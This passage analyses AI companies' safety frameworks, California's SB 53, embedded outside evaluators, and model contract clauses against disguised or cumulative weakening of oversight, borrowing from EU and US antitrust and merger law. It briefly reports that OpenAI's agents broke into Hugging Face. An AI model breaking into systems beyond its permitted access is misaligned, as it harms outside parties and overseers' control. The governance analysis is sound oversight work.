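OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (15 April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they name, appoints its members and makes the final decisions. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, though the board can reverse a decision.

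This version dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it. OpenAI also removed the "Low" and "Medium" levels as unused. The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that those levels had helped people compare models before the models became dangerous.

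In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The older framework remained in place.

| | Preparedness Framework | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
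| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no rule on halting development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they are agents that substantially advance the frontier, or reach the Critical level | Covered only in some cases |
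| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third parties" if it thinks deeper testing is needed and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Publishing changes | No deadline | Material changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Penalties under California's AI law | No | Yes |

Not For Private Gain calls the FGF a "watered-down version" of the older policy. This is right about the most important difference, the halt on development. The policies differ less on outside testing than they appear to, because the older promise applied only if OpenAI decided that testing was warranted. The FGF is broader in other respects. It covers much smaller disasters, and it restores a category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, manipulation, because it counts as a systemic risk under the European code. However, OpenAI has not yet set risk levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

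When OpenAI (2026) announced the FGF, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Keeping such a document is useful because a company that faced penalties for every sentence it published might publish only the legal minimum. But the separation also lets OpenAI drop its halt rule without changing the FGF, which is the document that carries penalties. Anthropic likewise puts its duties under California's law in a separate compliance framework, so the penalties largely do not apply to the RSP's voluntary promises either.

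Both companies' policies refer to competitors, in different ways. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI can lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released a model with safeguards at 50, OpenAI might lower its own to 55. If another company then released a model at 30, OpenAI might drop to 35. It would still be more protective than the least careful company each time, but the clause does not require it to compare the second reduction with the original 80.

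### The first model at the Critical level

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the April 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that one had reached it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

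OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had still not updated the framework when its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

This is hard to call a breach. OpenAI had said it "expected" to make the update, and the rule on halting development did not require OpenAI to specify its safeguards in any particular place. The company can answer that it slowed down, tightened security and described the new protections in public. In its tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

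But OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5% was a passing score. If it had published a standard of 95%, OpenAI would have had to improve the model, rely openly on its other safeguards, or explain why it had lowered the standard. Instead, it chose the standard while judging the results, when it was under pressure to release the model.

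OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards from training to release, but the company does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 framework by early December.

The people who apply a policy can also change while its text stays the same. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's framework requires company leaders to provide resources for preparedness work but sets no minimum number of staff.

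### What California requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

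Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. It could weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. The Act also requires a report on a new model by the time of its release, which might reveal the change sooner. The attorney general could argue that the old rule applied until the company published the new one, but the Act does not let the attorney general reject a new framework merely because it is weaker.

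If the overseer had to consent to a change, the old protection would stay in force while it considered the request. NextEra, for example, had to persuade the Texas commission before it could remove Oncor's independent directors. If a company only has to disclose a change afterwards, the new rule is already in force while critics object, and any model released in the meantime is already in use. Anthropic's RSP commits it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is slightly more than SB 53 requires. People can therefore learn of the change by the time it applies, but they still have little or no time to object beforehand.

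There is a good argument for letting companies change their safety policies without prior approval. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI needed to tighten its rules quickly, and waiting months for approval would have been dangerous. A state office that approved changes would also need experts to judge whether a new test was better than the old one. Even without prior approval, publishing the policies helps because customers, staff and journalists can compare versions and object. The tracking service behind ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) detected a change to the FGF's web page on 10 September 2026 and found only new formatting. Such a service can detect within hours that a promise has been removed, but not that a company has stopped keeping a promise it still publishes.

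### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access to a company's staff and models can check more than its published text. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

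| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to put in a contract, since someone with broad access can follow an unexpected lead. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's use of four organizations makes it less dependent on any one evaluator's judgement, but all four could miss a problem that is outside their agreed scopes. If OpenAI plans to release a model in 30 days and an assessor agrees to hold a report for 60, the public won't read any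 warning in it until a month after the release.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Their daily access is similar, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, because they work for an agency with a legal right to inspect it. SB 53 gives METR no such right. When an access agreement expires, the company can decline to renew it or offer narrower terms. Google's DeepMind also gave its health panel almost unrestricted access, and later ended that access.

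This gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the companies they assess. METR works with both, so it could continue its work if it lost access to one, but it might lose access to both if it became known for harsh reports. Under the RSP, Anthropic will not choose reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. That condition is sensible, but it will be harder to meet if evaluation inside AI companies becomes its own profession.

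The RSP's formal reviews of risk reports are separate from METR's access. Reviewers see all or part of a report with almost no redactions and can publicly criticize Anthropic's conduct as long as they protect confidential information. But the RSP requires such a review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The RSP also requires a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't have to assess whether those procedures kept people safe.

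## Writing clauses that reach disguised and cumulative changes

A company that writes its own safety policy can give itself as much discretion as it likes. In a binding agreement, the overseer has a say in the wording and can use it to try to prevent the small steps that weakened oversight in the earlier cases. An anti-circumvention clause forbids the company to reach a prohibited result indirectly. A notice clause requires it to report changes, and a cumulative trigger adds those changes together. Existing laws and court orders offer models for all three, although most have gaps.

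### Europe's general ban on evasion

The European Union (2022) wrote a very broad anti-circumvention rule into its Digital Markets Act. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Articles 5 to 7 list what gatekeepers must and must not do, and Article 13 forbids them from circumventing those rules. Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and ByteDance have had to comply since 7 March 2024, according to *Scare screens and dark patterns*, a note on the ban by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz.

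A company could try to escape the EU's Digital Markets Act by staying below its size thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. For example, a company with 60 million users might split its service into two with 30 million each. Article 13(1) forbids this, and the European Commission, which enforces the Act, can still designate the company as a gatekeeper, which makes it subject to the Act's obligations. Splitting the service therefore doesn't help the company, even if it is never punished for trying.

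Article 13(4) is much wider and bans "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance", whether contractual, commercial, technical or of any other kind, expressly including interface design. Under Article 13(6), a gatekeeper may not degrade its service for people who use their rights under the Act, or make those rights "unduly difficult" to use. Suppose a gatekeeper must let users install a rival's app store but first shows them five warning screens, and each screen makes 10% of the remaining users give up. The gatekeeper could defend any one screen as a security measure, but together they would turn away 41% of users (1 − 0.9⁵). The Commission would not have to prove that the gatekeeper meant to evade its duties, whereas the decree against Live Nation often depended on the company's purpose.

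If a gatekeeper circumvents its duties, the Commission can open proceedings and specify the measures the gatekeeper must take. It has six months to decide. This turns a vague ban into a specific order, so the gatekeeper can no longer claim that it didn't know what the law required. The Commission can still impose fines under its separate powers.

The Commission's first fines under the Act, in April 2025, were for breaches of specific duties in Article 5, so they are weak evidence of what the general ban can do by itself. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent to combine personal data. The Commission has also investigated the steps and information screens that Apple placed between iPhone users and rival app stores, which is closer to the conduct Article 13 describes. Glade Michel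 Wirtz calls the Act's specific rules both a strength and a weakness. They are relatively simple to apply, but a company can search them for gaps, which is a good reason to back them with a general ban.

### Why an American judge refused one

American courts are less willing to give a company a general instruction not to evade an order. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search through exclusive deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department and the states asked for the remedy to include general bans on retaliation and circumvention, but Judge Mehta (2025) refused both in *United States v. Google LLC*.

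He relied on Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" the acts it forbids or requires. The proposed ban on retaliation "in any form" gave no specifics, and he thought it would be hard to tell retaliation from "sharp-elbowed business conduct". The Live Nation decree had defined retaliation in more detail, but partly through exceptions that made violations harder to prove.

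The rule protects companies from punishment for acts they could not have known were forbidden. A person who disobeys an injunction can be imprisoned for criminal contempt. To convict, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly and wilfully disobeyed a clear and definite order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's withdrawn merger manual. This would be very difficult to prove for small steps that the company can plausibly defend.

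A company can agree to a less demanding standard, as Live Nation did in 2020, but even its amended decree was enforceable only where its terms were about as specific as Rule 65(d) requires. The rule applies to injunctions, so it does not limit how broadly the parties can word a contract such as OpenAI's memorandum with California. But if a judge later ordered OpenAI to keep a promise in the memorandum, the rule would require the order to describe what OpenAI must do.

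### How the Google judgment deals with evasion

The *Final Judgment* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered against Google on 5 December 2025 contains no general ban on evasion. It blocks many of the likely detours separately:

- Google may not license its app store on condition that a phone maker also installs its search app, its browser or its AI products.
- It may not replace a forbidden payment with a favour, because the judgment defines payment as "anything of value", including technical support and the certification of hardware.
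- Its deals for default placement can last no more than a year.
- It may not tie payment for placing its search app on one phone to placement on another. Every phone counts as a separate device, even if two are the same model.

These rules are clear enough to enforce, but the drafters had to foresee each workaround. This was hardest for AI products, which were changing quickly. In an opinion issued the same day, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Google's definitions because they could have left out future products that were not mobile apps. It also rejected the plaintiffs' definition, which covered anything that used generative AI and would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. The judgment instead covers products if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is "among [their] principal functions". Google cannot escape this definition by renaming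 a product or turning an app into a website, but it could still dispute what a product's principal functions are.

The judgment does use the word "circumvent", but in the instructions to its technical committee of five experts. The committee must notify the plaintiffs immediately if it has reason to believe Google is trying to circumvent any provision or "the intended purposes" of the judgment. A broad term is much less troubling here because a report to the plaintiffs starts an inquiry and does not punish anyone. The plaintiffs can also use the committee's reports as evidence when they enforce the judgment, which they could not do under Microsoft's decree.

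The judgment was due to take effect 60 days after the court entered it and to last six years, so most of the period in which Google might test these terms is still ahead.

### Combining a general ban, examples and quick rulings

A drafter who wants the breadth of Article 13 and the clarity of the Google judgment could combine them. For the safety committee in the invented company, the clause might read:

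> The company shall not use another entity, a contract, a new product or a series of steps to reach a result that this agreement forbids. For example, and without limiting this rule, the company shall not (a) transfer a covered product to an affiliate before that affiliate has signed this agreement; (b) treat a product as unreleased once more than 1,000 people outside the company can use it; or (c) leave a post on the committee's staff vacant for more than 60 days. Either party may ask the arbitrator whether a planned step breaks this rule. The arbitrator shall answer within 14 days.

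The examples would have covered the move to the sister company, the trial with forty thousand customers and the missing analyst. A court could enforce each example even if it found the general ban too vague. The words "without limiting this rule" matter because a judge may otherwise infer that the parties meant to allow anything they didn't list. The Google judgment addresses this by defining "including" as "including but not limited to".

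The general ban is narrower than a ban on circumvention because it covers only results that the agreement already forbids. A court might still refuse to punish a breach of it, and the quick ruling is meant for such cases. Once an arbitrator has ruled that a planned step breaks the agreement, the company can't claim that it misunderstood, and a judge who confirms the ruling can turn it into a specific order. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly noted in its manual that when the meaning of a decree is disputed, it may be better to ask for an order compelling compliance than to seek punishment. Speed also matters when conditions are temporary. Bloomberg and Comcast argued for 27 months about the word "neighborhood" while the conditions that contained it were running out.

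Judges may not want to answer many such questions. Courthouse News reports that Mehta was wary of refereeing small conflicts between Google and the technical committee, though he would hear significant objections. Erosion consists largely of small conflicts, so the model clause sends them to an arbitrator. Gatekeepers can similarly ask the European Commission whether their measures satisfy Articles 6 and 7, but it can decline to answer.

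Quick rulings can also be wrong, especially if the company describes its plan selectively. European Union law lets the Commission reopen a decision on a gatekeeper's measures if the decision relied on misleading information, the facts have changed materially or the measures turn out not to work. An arbitrator's ruling should be open to review on the same grounds. The drawback is that the company may hesitate to spend money on a reorganization that the arbitrator could reconsider.

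The Justice Department's manual suggests a useful test for any of these clauses, which is to ask how a judge who took no part in the negotiations would read it. A lawyer who didn't know the sellers' hopes and read HCA's promise not to "discontinue" services at Mission Hospital would probably have asked what would happen if a service were reduced but not ended.

### Notice before and after a change

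A ban is of little use if the overseer never hears about the change. X Corp.'s order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets the company report a corporate change up to 14 days afterwards. The FTC's standard clause in merger cases instead requires at least 30 days' notice before the company dissolves, merges or makes any other change that might affect its duties, including creating or selling a subsidiary. The word "might" helps because the company has to report even a change it believes will be harmless.

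| Rule | When the overseer must hear | Required wait | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp.'s FTC order | Within 14 days after the change | None | The change stands |
| California's AI law, SB 53 | Within 30 days after a material change to a safety framework | None | The change stands |
| Digital Markets Act, acquisitions | Before the deal closes | No minimum | The deal can close |
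| FTC merger orders | At least 30 days before | 30 days | The change can go ahead |
| OpenAI's memorandum, ¶19 | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | 21 days | Not stated |
| Google's new terms for ad licences | In time to object | A reasonable period, and at least two more weeks if the plaintiffs go to court | The terms can take effect |
| Texas utility sales | When the buyer applies | Until the commission decides, up to 180 days | The sale counts as approved |

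Notice after the fact is adequate for changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new compliance contact. It protects poorly against a merger or a mass dismissal, because an overseer who objects afterwards has to ask a judge to undo something that employees and investors already rely on.

Small acquisitions need particular attention because they can fall below the thresholds of ordinary merger law. Gatekeepers must tell the European Commission about any planned acquisition of a digital business, however small. The Justice Department's manual also recommended notice of deals that were too small for normal review but might affect competition. Mehta refused to impose a similar duty on Google because his findings against the company did not involve acquisitions. A court's remedy has to fit the violation, but parties negotiating an agreement can include any notice duty they both accept.

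The Google judgment has the most useful waiting rule. Google must license its search advertisements to certain competitors. Before adding terms to those licences, it must tell the technical committee and the plaintiffs and give them a reasonable time to object. If the plaintiffs object and go to court, Google must wait at least two weeks, or until the court rules if the court takes up the dispute. Under paragraph 19 of OpenAI's memorandum, California's attorney general has 21 days to study a change, file a case and persuade a judge to stop it. Under a rule like Google's, he would only have to study the change and file within those 21 days.

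Drafters also have to decide what it means if the overseer doesn't respond to a proposed change. If silence counts as refusal, a change cannot take effect unreviewed while the overseer is short of staff, but the overseer can block a good proposal by ignoring it. If silence counts as consent, the company gets a predictable answer, but an overseer that misses a deadline loses its chance to object. A reasonable compromise is to let the change go ahead but state that silence does not approve later changes, waive any right or alter the baseline. Otherwise the company could cite five unanswered notices as proof that the overseer accepted a weaker role.

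The waiting period should start only when the filing is complete, as it does under the memorandum with the California Attorney General. An overseer could misuse this rule by calling every filing incomplete, so the agreement should give the overseer perhaps five working days to name what is missing. Counting the waiting period in working days is also safer. If OpenAI filed a complete notice on Friday 18 December 2026, the 21 days would end on 8 January and contain only 13 working days.

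### How merger law adds up small purchases

Merger law has long dealt with buyers who split a large purchase into small ones. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino rules, an investor generally has to count the shares it already holds toward the filing threshold. If the threshold is $130 million, an investor with $100 million of a company's voting shares must file before buying another $40 million, although neither purchase reaches the threshold alone. The rules also generally add up asset purchases made from the same seller within 180 days. They disregard any device used to avoid filing, so a buyer who waits until day 181 for that reason may still have to file.

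Since 1 January 2026, a buyer checking whether an acquisition requires notification in Australia has generally had to add the target's Australian turnover to that of similar businesses it bought in the previous three years. Suppose a company with a turnover of A$300 million buys three clinics within three years, each with a turnover of A$18 million. Each clinic is below the A$50 million threshold for a buyer of that size, but the third purchase brings the total to A$54 million and requires notification.

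The Digital Markets Act counts violations instead of purchases. If the Commission issues three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, the gatekeeper's non-compliance counts as systematic. If the gatekeeper has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose remedies as severe as a breakup. This makes the consequences of a third violation much more severe than those of the first. But the rule would not detect erosion, because it counts only formal findings, and a gatekeeper that received one every five years would never have three within eight.

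### Counting from the baseline

An oversight agreement can apply the same idea to the overseer's own resources. Suppose a company must give notice when it cuts the committee's staff by at least 20%. Five cuts of 5% would together pass that threshold, though none would reach it alone.

| Cut | Loss compared with the previous state | Loss compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
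| 2 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% |

If the agreement compares staffing after each cut with the level just before it, the company never has to give notice, even if it makes 50 such cuts and removes 92% of the staff. If the agreement compares staffing with the baseline, the fifth cut requires notice.

A limited look-back period can fail in the same way. If the company makes one 5% cut a year, a three-year look-back never captures a loss of more than 14.3%. Such limits make sense in merger law, where old purchases may no longer affect competition and records become hard to find. But an overseer's staff losses don't reverse after three years, so an oversight agreement needs to measure cuts from a fixed starting date.

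The baseline should also stay in place after the company gives notice, with fresh notice required at total losses of 30%, 40% and so on. The next notice would then come at the seventh cut. If the fifth cut reset the baseline instead, the company would not have to give notice again until the tenth cut, when 40% of the staff had gone, and it would report another loss of 23%. Similarly, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino rules, an investor who has filed can keep buying for a time but must file again before crossing a higher threshold.

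Separate thresholds can miss the combined effect of several changes. A company could cut a committee's staff, its budget for outside experts and its time for review by 15% each without reaching a 20% threshold on any of them. If the committee's effectiveness is proportional to the product of all three, it falls by about 39% (1 − 0.85³). The agreement could require notice when any two measures have each fallen by 10%, which is crude but easy to check. It should not let the company offset a cut in one measure with an increase in another, since a larger travel budget does not make up for the loss of an engineer.

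A fixed baseline can become outdated as technology improves. Google must give competitors search results with the speed and reliability that its other customers would have received on the date of the judgment. This prevents Google from gradually making the service worse for everyone and claiming that it treats competitors equally, but it might also leave competitors with 2025 speeds while everyone else gets faster service. For search advertisements, the judgment requires the service that Google "ordinarily provides" to others, so competitors would share in any improvement but also in any decline. A promise to match whichever standard is higher would avoid both problems, though it would cost the company more.

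### What a running total can't measure

A running total suits things that people can count the same way each year, such as staff, money, days of review and the number of products covered. It cannot show whether the committee's analysts are competent, whether managers answer their questions honestly or whether members feel free to disagree. For example, a company could keep all the numbers steady while replacing an experienced engineer with someone who never objects.

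Changes to software are also hard to count. The Google judgment requires regular reports on changes to the auctions for search advertisements, because Mehta wanted to stop Google from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" the auctions. Hundreds of adjustments may each have a tiny effect, so the plaintiffs have to propose which ones Google must report. Google does not have to report experiments, only the changes that result from them. This saves much paperwork, but an experiment that runs for a year on half of all searches would be hard to distinguish from a change. An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting how long an experiment can last and how many people it can affect.

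When a quality can't be measured by counting, a clause can require the company to prove each year that it still meets the standard. The Google judgment requires this of competitors that receive Google's data. The plaintiffs preferred to audit a competitor only if it aroused suspicion, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight", and that the damage might be done by then. In an oversight agreement, an annual interview with the committee's members, without managers present, could serve the same purpose. It would depend on the members' honesty and could become a formality after a few years.

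### Redrafting paragraph 19 of OpenAI's memorandum

Paragraph 19 covers only four large changes, such as a change of control. It has no running total, and it does not mention the staff or working methods of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A redraft might look like this:

> **Baseline.** Within 60 days, the Foundation and the PBC shall give the Attorney General a signed record, as of 27 October 2025, of the SSC's authority, the models and businesses it oversees, its staff and budget, the information it receives and the time it has to review a model. **Listed changes.** They shall give 21 days' written notice before (a) any event already listed in this paragraph occurs; (b) the Foundation gives up any Class N shares; (c) the contract that gives the SSC its approval right is amended; or (d) a model or business is transferred to an entity that the SSC does not oversee. **Running total.**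 They shall give the same notice before any change that, together with all others since 27 October 2025, would reduce the SSC's staff, budget or review time by at least 20% of the baseline, and again at each further 10%. If an employee resigns, notice is due within seven days. **Waiting period.** No change that requires advance notice may take effect until 21 days after a complete notice. If the Attorney General applies to the court within that time, the change must wait for 14 days after the application or, if the court takes up the matter, until the court rules. **Silence.** If the Attorney General does not object, the change may take effect, but the silence does not alter the baseline or waive any right. **Emergencies.** A change needed to prevent imminent and serious harm may take effect at once, with notice within 48 hours. It counts towards the running total and ends after 30 days unless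 the parties have given ordinary notice.

Suppose that in October 2025 the SSC had ten days to review a model. OpenAI could cut this to nine days without telling California, but would have to give notice before cutting it to eight. The attorney general would then have 21 days in which he could ask why and go to court. He could not veto the cut, and in court he would have to show that it broke one of OpenAI's other promises, such as its promise to maintain an "effective approval right".

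The PBC would have to sign the new paragraph, because it makes many of these decisions and only the Foundation is a party to the memorandum. The PBC and the Foundation would both need a reason to agree to terms that the attorney general did not obtain in 2025.

### What the additions would cost

Recording the baseline would take the least work, but it might cause the first dispute, because OpenAI and the attorney general would have to agree on how the committee worked more than a year ago. OpenAI has not announced any staff for the SSC. If the record showed that it had none in October 2025, a rule against losing 20% of them would have no effect, and the parties would have to negotiate a minimum number instead. The record would also contain details of security reviews that could help an attacker if they leaked.

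The wider list could flood the attorney general's office with notices. Suppose OpenAI reported 500 changes a year, five of them harmful, and the office had 400 hours to review them. Reviewers would have 48 minutes for each change, and if they recognized one harmful change in five at that speed, they would find one a year. If a narrower list produced 50 notices that included four of the harmful changes, the office could spend eight hours on each. If it recognized 80% of the harmful ones, it would find about three. The redraft therefore lists only a few events and leaves ordinary staffing changes to the running total. OpenAI might still report far more than it had to, out of caution or to bury an important notice among trivial ones. A one-page summary that ranks changes by their effect on the SSC would help, although OpenAI would do the ranking.

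Someone would also have to pay for the reviews. The Foundation's duty to reimburse the California Attorney General for experts would cover some of the new events, such as a transfer of Class N shares. But it applies only to "transactions", and a cut in the committee's staff is probably not one, so the parties would need to amend paragraph 20 as well.

The running total would require OpenAI to keep consistent records for years and would invite disputes over who counts as the committee's staff. It would also require notice of improvements. If better testing tools let the SSC do ten days' work in six, and OpenAI shortened the reviews by one day at a time, it would have to explain the cuts to the attorney general three times: before going to eight days, to seven and to six. A single cut to six days would require only one notice. Giving notice is a light burden when a change is easy to justify,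 but OpenAI might postpone the change to avoid drawing attention to it.

The waiting period would usually last three weeks, or five if the attorney general went to court and the judge did not act. It would delay changes to the oversight arrangements but not model releases or repairs to a dangerous model. However, an urgent security response can require changing the oversight arrangements too. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI might need to move security staff away from the SSC's work or keep details of an unrepaired weakness from some people, including the committee's own advisers. Waiting three weeks to make those changes could leave other companies exposed.

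The emergency clause would let OpenAI act first in such a case. The European Union is stricter with gatekeepers, which must ask the Commission to suspend a duty provisionally on grounds of public health or security, and wait for its answer. That makes the exception harder to abuse, but an attorney general's office might take days to answer a request that OpenAI's engineers needed to act on within hours. The redraft allows faster action at a greater risk of abuse, which it limits by ending each emergency change after 30 days. OpenAI could still declare one emergency after another, but each would count towards the running total, so the attorney general could at least see how much of the committee's power the changes had removed.
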